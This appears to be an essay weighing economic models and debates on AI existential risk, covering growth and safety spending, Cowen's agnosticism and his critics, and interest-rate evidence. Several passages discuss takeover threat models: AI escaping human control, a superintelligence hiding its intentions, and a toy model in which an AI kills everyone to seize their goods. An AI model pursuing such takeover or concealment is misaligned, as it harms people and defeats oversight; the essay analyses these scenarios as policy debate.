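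While people are poor, the planner spends nothing on safety and lets the hazard rise with technology. Above a certain level of wealth, safety becomes worth buying and the hazard starts to fall. Economists call this kind of rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some of them see a similar one in pollution. Aschenbrenner borrowed the phrase "time of perils" for the years around the peak, when people are advanced enough to destroy themselves but not yet rich enough to pay much to avoid it.

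The simulation in the 2024 paper starts in 1949 and puts the risk of catastrophe at 0.1 percent a year today, peaking about 25 years from now. Humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely is about 65 percent, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would raise it by only about 0.7 percentage points. Few libertarians would enjoy the future the paper describes. Its formulas imply that people could eventually raise their consumption by 2 percent a year, but would choose to raise it by only 0.8 percent and give up the rest for safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner write that growth helps largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe", and that nothing in their paper supports Marc Andreessen's hostility to AI regulation.

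Some evidence suggests that rich societies behave this way. Clancy (2023) notes in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* that health has taken a rising share of both research and total spending, and that the cost of complying with American health, safety and environmental rules has climbed steeply since 1970. But a heart operation benefits the person who pays for it, while protection from extinction benefits everyone, including countries that contributed nothing, so each country has a reason to leave it to others.

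The result also requires the value of additional consumption to fall quickly enough as consumption grows. Economists measure the rate of this fall with a number, γ, which I will call curvature.

At a curvature of 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. Above 1, well-being approaches a ceiling. The planner shifts resources to safety fast enough for humanity to have any chance of long-term survival only if the curvature is above 1. Most economists' estimates are above 1, so this condition is probably met.

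Other conditions are less so. Safety spending has to be effective enough for people to lower the hazard while keeping their consumption constant (β must exceed α). Aschenbrenner had already found that catastrophe may be unavoidable if a larger economy is much more dangerous and research quickly runs into diminishing returns. Safety efforts also have to respond to technology. In one of the 2024 paper's counterexamples, protective policies improve on a fixed timetable while everything else accelerates, and a catastrophe that people might have avoided becomes certain.

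The philosopher David Thorstad had a different objection to the original model, according to Harris's (2023) *Summary* of his work. Aschenbrenner had tied risk to consumption, but Thorstad argued that the worst risks come from particular technologies, which people don't create simply by consuming more. The newer model ties risk to technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner believe this answers his objection.

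### When speed is the danger

The calculation changes if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn that may contain one fatal ball. Drawing faster doesn't make any ball more dangerous, but it means more draws each year. In the earlier example, doubling the speed doubles the hazard to 0.4 percent a year for fifty years, which brings the total risk back to 18 percent. If haste also makes people careless, so that doubling the speed quadruples the yearly hazard, the total rises to 33 percent.

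Trammell and Aschenbrenner distinguish transition risk, which comes from developing new technologies, from state risk, which comes from living with technologies that already exist. They found that faster growth could either raise or lower transition risk. Good policy can help make faster growth safer when one precaution covers many experiments, as wastewater monitoring does for pandemics. It helps less when every laboratory needs its own safety equipment.

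In a later version, *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), Trammell and Aschenbrenner combine the two kinds of danger and ask which growth rate is safest. They conclude that it is typically positive and "may easily be high". Cowen posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution, in a post also titled *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), with the comment "Self-recommending". But the safest rate can be finite if experimenting faster makes each experiment riskier, according to a passage from the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

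As an invented example, suppose existing technologies carry a hazard of 0.2 percent a year, and new ones add 0.1 percent at today's pace of development, a figure that quadruples whenever the pace doubles. If reaching safety takes a century at today's pace, the total risk is about 26 percent. It rises to about 36 percent at half the pace, because people spend two centuries in danger, and also at four times the pace, because new technologies then add 1.6 percent a year. The safest pace in this example is about 1.4 times today's.

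Loss of control over AI looks mostly like transition risk. The danger comes from building and releasing a system more capable than any before it, and each new system brings another chance of catastrophe. Building systems twice as fast would not change the total risk if developers could make each one equally safe in half the time. Some safety work can speed up too, since AI now helps with research, but developers also learn by watching one generation of systems in use before they build the next, and that takes time.

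*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models this question. It first assumes that as total computing power grows, a given share of it yields no more knowledge when devoted to safety but becomes more valuable when used to serve customers. If the part of safety research that uses computing power instead improves with the square root of the total, the effects of growing computing power cancel out. The model also assumes that the value of AI services stays the same however rich people become, which removes the wealth effect that makes Trammell and Aschenbrenner's planner buy safety.

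Other dangers fit the state-risk model better. Nuclear weapons and engineered pathogens threaten people for as long as they lack good defences, and a capable AI might supply those defences sooner. Faster AI could therefore lower these risks while raising the risk of losing control of AI, but no one has reliably measured either effect. A participant in the forum discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* suspected that the case for speed fails if risk is low today and AI would drive it very high. Even a very high risk is no reason to delay if people must eventually face it anyway, but spending more on safety first, as the participant wanted, might reduce it.

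James Pethokoukis, a writer in the progress movement, went much further in *AI acceleration* (Faster, Please!). After summarising the 2024 paper, he concluded that slowing AI "may be the biggest risk of all". The paper gives little support for this, because its strongest results concern state risk and technology in general, whereas he was writing about one technology whose main danger may lie in its development.

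### Rivals in place of a planner

The planner in these models also acts for everyone, and no such planner exists. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's draft, one commenter argued that countries build dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, and that this fear doesn't fade as they get richer. If so, the commenter thought, safety doesn't depend mainly on the level of consumption, and governments would do better to work on avoiding war.

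Companies racing to build AI face a similar problem. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models two rivals who would both suffer if either caused a catastrophe. A planner would count the harm to both and wait until the benefits justified it. But a rival who thinks the other is careless has a reason to move first, so those most worried about catastrophe may race hardest. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) found that giving each firm more resources always brings advanced AI sooner but can raise or lower the risk, depending on how much the firms already have.

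Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, raise an objection specific to AI. A Kuznets curve requires people to notice the danger and then change course. If an AI's values become fixed before anyone realises that growth is raising the risk, people may no longer control how wealth is spent and may be unable to reduce the risk.

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* that developing advanced AI in an economy organised around growth is likely to raise existential risk. They recommend capping resource use and favouring AI tools over autonomous agents. Trammell and Aschenbrenner would agree that bad policy can make growth dangerous, but would answer that giving up growth leaves people stuck with the dangers they already have.

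### What risk would be worth taking

Even if AI raises the risk of extinction, its benefits might justify some of that risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones tries to calculate how much. He starts from the values American officials place on lives, which imply that a year of life is worth about $250,000, roughly six times what the average American consumes in a year.

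In a simplified example, people make a one-off choice about whether to use AI that would multiply everyone's consumption by 55 but has some chance of killing everyone. Today's consumption is 1, today's well-being is 6, and death counts as 0. A small increase in consumption from today's level adds the same amount of well-being. Under log utility, well-being is 6 plus the natural logarithm of consumption, so success raises it to about 10. The gamble breaks even when the chance of survival is 6 in 10, so people should accept up to a 40 percent risk of extinction. With a curvature of 2, well-being is 7 minus 1 divided by consumption. Success then raises it only to 6.98, and the acceptable risk drops to about 14 percent. Even infinite wealth would barely raise the acceptable risk, because well-being can never exceed 7.

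In Jones's first model, people choose how long to run the AI. Each year of use raises consumption by 10 percent and carries a 1 percent chance of extinction. Under log utility, they should run it for forty years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a total extinction risk of about one in three. With a curvature of 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when consumption has risen 57 percent and the total risk is 4 percent. These total risks are lower than 40 and 14 percent because people can stop as soon as another year is no longer worth the danger. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, they shouldn't start at all, because a year's growth would be worth 0.1 units of well-being, while a 2 percent chance of losing 6 units is an expected loss of 0.12.

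Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-time risk, and compares a world with AI to one that grows by 2 percent a year without it. The table gives the highest chance of extinction that he considers worth accepting.

| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
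| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

At a curvature of 2, the figure for infinite consumption is 7.1 percent, whereas the one-off choice would give 14.3 percent. It is lower because people who turn down AI still get richer through ordinary growth, which halves what they lose by refusing.

Longer lives change the answer because the gain, like the loss from extinction, is in years of life. More consumption runs into the ceiling on well-being, but a second century of life can be as good as the first. Jones supposes that AI might cut the death rate from 1 percent a year to 0.5 percent, doubling life expectancy to 200 years. In his model, people discount future well-being by 1 percent a year, and the chance of dying adds another 1 percent. Halving the death rate lowers the combined discount rate from 2 to 1.5 percent, which makes a life worth a third more and would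 by itself justify a 25 percent risk of extinction.

This comparison makes AI look somewhat better than it should, because Jones assumes that without AI consumption would grow but the death rate would stay fixed. The error is probably small. Clancy estimates that world life expectancy has recently risen by about a third of a year per year, and at that pace ordinary progress would take three centuries to add another hundred years.

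Caring more about future generations can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces death rates. With almost no discounting, a curvature of 2 and infinite consumption, the acceptable risk falls to 3 percent if AI leaves death rates unchanged, as a longtermist would expect. If AI halves death rates, the acceptable risk rises to 91 percent, because future generations would live longer too. The 91 percent figure depends on the birth rate staying constant while the death rate falls, which makes the population grow faster forever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births each year, Jones gets 50 percent.

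None of these figures shows that people should take the gamble now. Jones notes that it may be better to wait while safety research lowers the risk, but his model doesn't include that option. Houlden's extension, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, does consider pauses, and a correction in August 2025 showed that pausing was better than not pausing in some cases. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom often favours moving quickly until superintelligence is possible, then pausing briefly before full deployment.

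### How much to spend on safety

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that people will build AI regardless and asks how much they should pay to make it safer. Jones compares the risk with that of Covid-19, a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to it, and many experts think AI is at least that dangerous. If a life is valued at $10 million, and only people now alive are counted, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head.

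In Jones's main scenario, there is a 1 percent risk of extinction in ten years' time. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. He finds that people should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade, which would cut the risk to 0.67 percent. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, though it was zero in a third of them.

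These shares look too high on Jones's own valuation, at least in the March 2025 draft. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost each American about $134,000, while cutting the risk by a third of a percentage point is worth about $33,000. The equations seem to count ten years of spending but only one year of the enjoyment people give up to pay for it. If that were corrected, even the first dollar of safety spending in the main scenario would return less than fifty cents.

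The case for spending more still holds, but it depends on finding cheap ways to reduce the risk. Jones had to guess how effective the money would be, and the first few billion dollars may achieve far more than his formula allows. Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending to prevent catastrophes, even without special concern for the far future. If they are right, today's governments behave very differently from the planner who keeps growth safe in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model.

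### Whose forecasts to believe

Clancy examined the progress movement's favourite cause, faster science, by asking what would happen if all science stopped for one year. He estimates that income would be 0.25 percent lower in every later year, and that the world would lose a little over half of the usual annual gain in life expectancy. But a dangerous period in which small groups can engineer deadly viruses would also start a year later. He left out the dangers of AI itself because companies, not academic scientists, now drive its progress.

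He introduces the calculation with the example of a parent who cares about a child and a grandchild. A year of science would raise the grandchild's lifetime well-being by about 0.39 percent, through higher income and longer life, but it would also expose both descendants to one more year of danger. The parent should want the science as long as the chance of dying in that year is below about 0.2 percent. In a fuller model with realistic lifespans, the threshold is 0.13 percent.

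Clancy estimated the size of the danger from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 170 people made forecasts, then revised those forecasts after arguing with one another. Half were superforecasters, who had done well at predicting events over short periods, and the others were experts on particular risks. Clancy calculated that the superforecasters' answers implied an added risk of death of 0.0021 percent a year, equivalent to another Covid-19 every 48 years. The biosecurity experts' answers implied 0.0385 percent, or one every two and a half years. Both risks are far below the threshold. Even on the experts' figures, a dollar spent on science does 48 times as much good as a dollar given to somebody earning $50,000 a year, compared with 69 times if there were no new danger.

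The conclusion is much less clear when extinction is considered. The superforecasters' answers imply that the chance of engineered viruses causing extinction is about 1 in 625,000 a year, while the experts' imply about 1 in 4,400. Clancy then asked how valuable the future beyond the present era would have to be to justify pausing science. In the model with realistic lifespans, it would have to be worth about 19,000 years of the whole world's present well-being using the superforecasters' figures, but only 95 years using the experts'.

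The choice of forecaster therefore matters only for people whose valuation falls between those numbers. Under either forecast, someone who considers only the next few generations can support faster science, while a longtermist who expects humanity to flourish for millions of years would pause it unless science also makes the dangerous period shorter or safer. It might, since both groups expected the yearly risk of engineered pandemics to decline after 2050. A pause would also achieve nothing if scientists had already published the dangerous knowledge and bad actors were only waiting for AI good enough to help them use it.

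Clancy put the chance of AI transforming society at 1.6 percent a year, which looks low by late 2026. A higher figure would strengthen the case for a pause, because the benefits of science arrive later than the dangers and might never arrive in the form he modelled. He still leans towards the superforecasters. Only 14 biosecurity experts took part, and the tournament rewards accuracy only on questions that resolve by 2030. Neither group has a track record on the risk of extinction over a century.

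## Uncertainty and the burden of proof

Clancy had to choose between two groups of forecasters whose estimates of extinction risk differed more than a hundredfold. Tyler Cowen thinks nobody should put much faith in such estimates. In March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, he posted an essay called *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on Marginal Revolution. The Free Press, an online magazine, reprinted it that May as *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (Cowen, 2023).

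### Cowen's essay

Cowen thinks most living Americans have spent their lives in a bubble "outside of history", in which the United States dominated much of the world and technology never changed radically. He thinks AI is about to bring radical technological change, and that conflict over Ukraine or Taiwan may end American dominance.

1. Nobody can foresee the effects of a transformative technology. The first printers had no idea what the press would do. It helped to bring about the scientific revolution, but also the Wars of Religion and the spread of books by Lenin and Hitler. Anyone replaying history would still choose to have it.

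2. Every specific scenario is therefore unlikely. Cowen calls this attitude "radical agnosticism". Extinction by AI is a distant possibility, but so is every other future that people describe in detail. He adds a psychological warning. Destruction is easier to imagine than a complicated world that holds together, so the longer people argue about the future, the gloomier they get.

3. Standing still is not an option. Critics ask whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land. He replies that the old stability is ending anyway, and that people should at least get something in return for the upheaval.

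4. So America should "take the plunge". AI could bring immense benefits, help with other existential risks and prolong American dominance. If Americans waited, they would face a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem. Cowen saw no hope of an international agreement when governments couldn't even revive the World Trade Organization.

He does not oppose safety research. He wants people to work on alignment and has paid for some of that work through Emergent Ventures.

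### Ten unlikely disasters

The second step drew the most criticism. In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Scott Alexander accused Cowen of arguing that because the situation is completely uncertain, it will be fine. Alexander imagined astronomers spotting a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth, and argued that nobody would be reassured by not knowing what would happen next.

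Alexander looked for a better version of Cowen's argument. Cowen may have meant that inventions have never killed everyone, so people should assume AI won't either. But that conclusion depends on what AI is compared with. Humanity has survived perhaps a hundred major inventions, yet on about a dozen occasions a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human or near-human one, and by Alexander's account it wiped out its predecessor every time. Or Cowen may have meant that extinction is only one of many possibilities. The aliens might be missionaries, scientists or long dead, and with a hundred such stories, each might seem to deserve a 1 percent chance. But anyone can invent more stories, and nothing makes them equally likely.

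Small probabilities also add up. Suppose someone thinks of ten ways in which AI could cause a catastrophe and gives each a 2 percent chance. Each is unlikely, as Cowen says, but if no two can happen together, the chance that one of them will happen is 20 percent. If they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 minus 0.98 to the tenth power, or about 18 percent. The total is much lower only if the scenarios overlap heavily. For example, if all ten require AI to escape human control, and the chance of that is 3 percent, the total can't exceed 3 percent. Cowen declines in his essay to argue about whether AI will escape control, which is the question that needs debating.

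The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who agrees with Cowen about growth and about most regulation, centred his reply on this point. He expects anything smarter and faster than people, able to copy itself and directed at some goal, to end up in control, whatever the details, much as somebody early in the Industrial Revolution could have predicted that industrial countries would dominate the rest without knowing how. He also argued that if Cowen truly had no idea what AI would do, he should expect the worst, because very few possible arrangements of matter contain anything that people value. That conclusion is too pessimistic. Developers train AI on human writing and reward it for being useful, so its goals are hardly a random draw from everything possible, even if they turn out to be wrong.

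Alexander overreached as well. He proposed that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a 50 percent chance. By that rule, "AI kills everyone", "AI makes everyone rich" and "AI fizzles out" would each get 50 percent. He estimated a 33 percent chance of extinction but didn't derive that number in the post. Ignorance alone can't justify any of these numbers, or a very low one.

Cowen had asked for historical reasoning instead of "nine-part arguments" from the internet. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had debated him at an Emergent Ventures conference, replied in *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk* with the example of the early Cold War, when false alarms nearly set off a nuclear war. He expects advanced AI to be the most powerful weapon ever built, and researchers don't know how to control it reliably. He argues that people don't need a detailed story of how an accident would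 happen to want reliable control of nuclear missiles, and that the same is true of AI. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 5 percent over twenty years.

Aschenbrenner also recalled that Cowen had been agnostic before. When Holden Karnofsky argued in 2022 that very capable AI might arrive soon, Cowen answered that such forecasts made his head hurt. Progress then came faster than most people expected, and some of those who had predicted it, including founders of Anthropic, were also worried about controlling AI. Their record deserves some weight, but they had predicted that larger models would be more capable, which is different from predicting what a superintelligence would do.

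### The argument from rivalry

According to Aschenbrenner, Cowen complained that Alexander and Mowshowitz had failed to address his argument about China, among other things. This was unfair to Mowshowitz, who discussed the argument at some length, but Cowen was right to stress it because it is the best part of his case.

Mowshowitz used made-up figures to show why. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50 percent if America builds advanced AI quickly and 75 percent if China builds it. If an American halt would let China get there first, halting raises the risk by 25 percentage points. Halting would also be a mistake if the figures were 2 and 3 percent. An American president in that position wouldn't need to know how dangerous AI is, only which country would handle it better. Cowen can therefore recommend going ahead without claiming that AI is safe, so accusing him of the safe uncertainty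 fallacy doesn't refute his argument.

But this version of the argument depends on forecasts too. It holds only if China would carry on if America stopped, China would be the more dangerous developer, and the two governments could not reach an agreement. These are predictions about how states will respond to a radical new technology over years or decades, which Cowen says nobody is good at making.

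Aschenbrenner shares his pessimism about a treaty and explains it better. The nuclear agreements of the 1980s were stable because both sides kept thousands of warheads, so a country that cheated would have gained little. In AI, better algorithms and chips make powerful systems easier to build every year, so a country that cheated could soon overtake those that had stopped. Still, he wanted America to stay ahead while spending billions of dollars on learning to control its systems, with independent auditors checking powerful models before release, rather than simply go as fast as it could. A country with a lead can use part of it to work on safety and remain ahead, so rivalry is a much better argument against stopping alone than for maximum speed.

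The chances of an agreement also depend on what the Chinese government believes. The economics blogger Noah Smith argued in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (September 2026) that safety advocates need to frighten China as well as the sceptics at home. If evidence of danger could persuade Beijing to cooperate, the size of the risk matters even to someone who starts by seeing China as a rival.

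### Asking for a model

In the spring of 2023 Cowen also began asking AI's critics to model the risk. *Where's the foom?* reproduces his request for a refereed paper in a leading science journal, with "a formal model or calibration of some sort", showing that the risk is fairly high. In April, according to New Savanna's *Can we make sense of AI Doom?* (2023), he wrote a post with a title ending "Model this!" in response to a paper claiming that natural selection favours AIs over humans. In May he said on the podcast EconTalk that nobody had produced a single model in about twenty years of discussion. He said people worried about Covid or climate change have models that others can inspect and test against data, whereas people worried about AI write long posts that pile one argument on another. His blog entry on the episode, *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023), includes a summary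 in which he also faults them for being too willing to give power to the state to reduce an uncertain risk.

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, one of the three papers people suggested, divides the argument into six steps and multiplies their probabilities. The blogger Rohit Krishnan had already built something similar based on the Drake equation, which astronomers use to estimate the number of civilisations in the galaxy. Such exercises show where two people disagree, but each probability is somebody's judgment. An economist would want to see the outcome follow from the incentives of companies, governments and the AIs themselves.

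*A Basic Economics-Style Model of AI Existential Risk* was an attempt to supply that. It starts from a textbook economy in which each consumer has some goods to begin with and trades them at market prices. Consumer i's goods are worth p·eᵢ, where p is the list of prices and eᵢ the list of goods, and the consumer can spend no more than that. Consumer 1 is a superintelligent AI, which makes one additional choice, k, before trading starts:

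- If k = 0, the AI trades like everybody else, with a budget of p·e₁.
- If k = 1, it kills the others and takes their goods, and its budget becomes p·(e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ).

The theorem is that an equilibrium with k = 1 always exists, and that no other equilibrium is better for the AI. The proof is that an AI that has killed everyone owns everything, and no trade could improve on that because the AI always prefers more goods to fewer. When 99 people and one AI each start with one unit of a single good, the AI ends up with a hundred units if it kills everyone, compared with one if it trades.

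The author admitted that this feels "almost like cheating". The model assumes that the AI can kill everyone, that its wants are unlimited, and that nobody has given it a goal that rules out killing. One reader pointed out that the people in the model produce nothing, so the AI loses nothing by their deaths. In a model with production, it might do better by keeping them alive and trading. The exercise gave Cowen assumptions to discuss, as he had requested. But he had also asked for evidence that the risk is high, and a model that assumes the dangerous abilities can't provide it.

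Economists have since done more elaborate work. Growiec and Prettner's "The Economics of p(doom)" comes closer to the request. James Pethokoukis, who usually argues for speed, wrote in *Faster, Please!* that he took its message to be "Shut it down." But like Charles Jones's calculations, the paper mainly works out what people should do given some probability of doom, which has to come from elsewhere.

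The case for AI risk may always have to rely partly on argument without a formal model. Researchers can model and test parts of it, such as how quickly AI speeds up AI research, but they have no data on superintelligences taking over. Nobody has a calibrated model of a war over Taiwan either, and Cowen takes that danger seriously. His request for a model also conflicts with his essay's claim that nobody can predict the effects of a transformative technology. If that is true, no model of those effects should convince him. Nor does he always accept the models that exist. When the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why he rejected Jones's growth model, in which a large enough increase in population produces explosive growth, Cowen called it "far too much a one-factor model". That is a reasonable objection, and critics of AI risk models can fairly make it too, but it means that a published model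 would not have settled the matter.

### What interest rates can show

On the EA Forum in early 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed using real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, instead of a model to infer what investors believe about AI. People have less reason to save if they expect AI either to make them much richer or to kill them, and those who expect to be richer would also like to borrow against their future income. Both expectations should therefore push rates up. Rates on loans of thirty to fifty years were low, so either transformative AI was a long way off or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023) later presented an academic version of the argument.

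A standard formula gives the size of the effect. The real interest rate is roughly ρ + δ + γg, where ρ is impatience, δ is the yearly chance of extinction, g is the growth of consumption and γ is the curvature from Jones's calculations. With impatience of 1 percent, a curvature of 1, growth of 2 percent and no extinction risk, the rate is 3 percent. The table uses the same assumptions for a thirty-year loan. In the boom, growth jumps from 2 to 10 percent after ten years.

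| What lenders expect | Real rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary growth, no danger | 3.0% |
| 5% chance of extinction within thirty years | 3.2% |
| 20% chance of extinction within thirty years | 3.7% |
| 20% chance of a boom | 3.6% |
| A certain boom | 8.3% |

If an economic boom were certain, the rise in interest rates would be impossible to miss. A one-in-five chance of a boom would raise them only a little, because lenders care most about being repaid in the futures where they are still relatively poor. A 20 percent chance of extinction, spread over thirty years, would add only about 0.7 percentage points.

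During 2025 the American government could borrow for thirty years at roughly 2.5 percent above inflation, about a point more than in early 2023. If investors confidently expected explosive growth, the rate would be much higher. But it is almost no help in judging whether they put the chance of extinction at 1 percent or 20 percent, since government borrowing could just as easily explain a one-point rise.

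Even the link between growth and rates is open to dispute. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) included the objection that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI brings cures for fatal diseases, for instance, people may want to save for them, which would hold rates down. In *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, Maresca (2025) models households that compete to build up wealth before the technology arrives. Their expectations alone could push one-year rates from their usual level of about 3 percent to between 10 and 16 percent. If Maresca is right, normal short-term rates are stronger evidence that investors don't expect a transformation soon.

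### Why the worriers don't short the market

Cowen prefers a more personal test, asking people who think AI will end in disaster why they aren't betting on a fall in the stock market. At a Roots of Progress conference in 2024, several people told him that the end would come as a complete surprise because a superintelligent AI would hide its intentions. He replied in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that, on this view, markets won't fall even partly in advance, whatever happens along the way.

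Cowen returned to the subject in August 2026, after the journalist Tom Chivers wrote that he expected AI to boost the economy enormously, with a small chance that it would kill everyone, so betting against the market would be either costly or pointless. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), Cowen recommended spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, contracts that pay out if prices fall below a set level, and keeping everything else invested. He argued that most bad scenarios include a period of visible trouble, when the puts could be sold at a profit. Since hardly any people who worry about AI buy puts, he suspects that deep down they think AI "really won't be that bad after all". When Rob Wiblin and others objected, Cowen asked in Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026) how people could be so sure of their view now if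 the coming evidence would persuade nobody else.

This is a fair question for anyone who expects a series of growing disasters, but it has less force against someone who expects a boom followed by a sudden loss of control. If that person puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent and expects a market crash first in a quarter of those cases, the puts would have a 2.5 percent chance of paying off because of AI catastrophe, and there might be little time to spend the money. Cowen's inference about people's secret beliefs is weaker still, because it would also imply that anyone who fears nuclear war but holds no puts against it doesn't really fear it.

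Many people who worry about AI have bet on their beliefs, but by investing in AI rather than betting against the market. In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) recalled that the best investment advice he had received from people worried about AI was to buy shares in the chipmaker Nvidia. They agree with the optimists that AI will be enormously powerful, and for an investor that matters more than a chance of extinction. Yglesias thinks that it is people who see AI as a bubble who should be betting against the market. Aschenbrenner founded a hedge fund, Situational Awareness, to invest in the AI boom. Cowen mentions that the fund lost $35 billion in two weeks in July 2026.

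### Refusing to give a number

The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the odds, as in a casino, from uncertainty, where no meaningful probability can be given. Many people in the progress movement think AI presents Knightian uncertainty, so they decline to state a p(doom).

They have some evidence for their view. Besides Alexander's 33 percent and Aschenbrenner's 5 percent over twenty years, Smith quotes Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. All three have followed the subject closely, yet their estimates differ severalfold. On some of Jones's assumptions, the lowest of these risks would be worth taking and the highest would not.

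*Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* makes the stronger claim that once a question concerns events more than a decade away and requires several assumptions to hold, its answer is no longer knowable even in theory. The post calls this uncertainty "aleatory", the usual word for the randomness of dice, but people can give exact odds for dice. And while a story that needs several assumptions to be true is less probable for that reason, we can only say so if we treat it as having a probability.

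Clara Collier made a broader objection in her exchange with Crawford, that if the uncertainty is that deep, nobody can forecast anything about AI. Few people in the movement accept that conclusion. In the essay recommending radical agnosticism, Cowen predicted that AI would be transformational and that the good would considerably outweigh the bad. He has since told an interviewer, in Sana Labs' *Tyler Cowen*, that slow adoption will limit AI's effect on growth more than its quality will. These forecasts are sensible, but it is hard to see why only the bad outcomes should be beyond prediction.

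Refusing to give a probability doesn't favour going ahead with AI, either. One rule for choosing without probabilities is to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. No outcome is worse than extinction, so the rule counts against AI if AI could cause it. Supporters of AI can answer that humanity might also go extinct without it, through war or an engineered virus. If so, the rule doesn't favour either option, and one has to ask whether extinction is more likely with AI or without it.

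Cowen's better reply is that people rarely have to decide about AI as a whole. In a column that Advisor Perspectives republished in November 2023, he argued that nobody is going to stop AI, so people should ask what would make it safer instead of asking "What is your 'p'?" The mathematician Timothy Gowers reached a similar position in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute for mathematicians because he didn't know how worried to be and thought that, with so much at stake, more people should try to find out. He calculated that if their work reduced the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, it would save more than eight million lives on average. Cowen also supports more research. But choosing among safety measures still requires estimating how much each would reduce the risk, which can be harder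 than estimating the risk itself.

### Whether Cowen has changed his mind

Cowen's view of extinction risk has barely changed since 2023, though he now sounds less agnostic. By November 2023 he thought AI was more likely to lower existential risk than raise it, because better science would help with other dangers, though he admitted that nobody could measure the balance. He also said that in another context people might call the case for stopping AI pseudo-science. Book Haven's *Tyler Cowen* quotes him as saying he had "never been convinced that AI will rise up and destroy the world". By August 2026 he was citing the portfolios of people worried about AI as a sign that it won't be that bad.

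Cowen also still relies on the argument from international rivalry. In March 2026 he argued in The Free Press that America's enemies won't restrain AI even if its own government is tempted to. In February 2026, on The Long Game podcast episode *AI With a Western Soul*, he had called the Western outlook of the smartest AIs arguably the biggest "soft power win in all of human history". That summer he answered "Not much" when asked what could stop or significantly slow AI.

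He has moved further on what AI will be able to do. The Cato Institute's *AI Must We Act Now* describes a statement he signed in 2026 with hundreds of economists, AI researchers and industry figures. The signatories agreed that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, that this could bring great wealth but also large-scale job losses, and that policymakers must act now to build "guardrails" and other institutions to steer it. These three propositions don't mention extinction, so he conceded nothing on that point by signing, but he did endorse a ten-year forecast about a transformative technology and a call to prepare for it.

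The economist John Cochrane objected to the statement in terms close to Cowen's in 2023. He told the Cato Institute that economists are terrible at understanding completely new technologies, and that it makes no sense to demand that somebody steer AI while admitting that nobody knows what it will do. He said that nobody had required regulators to tell Orville Wright how to set his flaps, and that people made flying safer by fixing problems as they appeared.

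## Doubts about superintelligence

Cowen and Cochrane doubt that anyone can forecast what AI will do. Other defenders of progress are willing to forecast, and they reject Premises 1 and 2, that AI may far exceed human ability and that its goals may differ from ours. They expect that superintelligence will either never arrive or not behave as the risk argument requires. David Deutsch and Steven Pinker, two of the movement's main sources, take this position for different reasons. Walker brought them together to discuss AI and p(doom) in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*, introducing Pinker as an empirical defender of the Enlightenment and Deutsch as one who argues from first principles.

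### People as universal explainers

Deutsch's view of AI follows from a theory of knowledge that he took from the philosopher Karl Popper and developed in his 2011 book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch thinks that knowledge grows by conjecture and criticism, and that nobody has ever learned anything by generalising from observations, as many people suppose scientists do. For example, people looked at the stars for thousands of years, but they could not learn just by looking that the stars were distant suns. Somebody had to guess it, and other people had to criticise the guess and find it better than its rivals. On this theory, the best knowledge consists of explanations, which are accounts of what exists and why it behaves as it does.

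Deutsch argues that anyone who can create explanations can in principle understand anything that is understandable. He compares this with computing, where any computer above a fairly modest level of complexity can run any program that another can, given enough time and memory. He thinks human minds have crossed a similar threshold, and he calls people "universal explainers". If he is right, there can be no higher kind of mind that is to ours as ours is to a chimpanzee's. A machine might think faster or remember more, but people could use the same hardware to extend their own minds.

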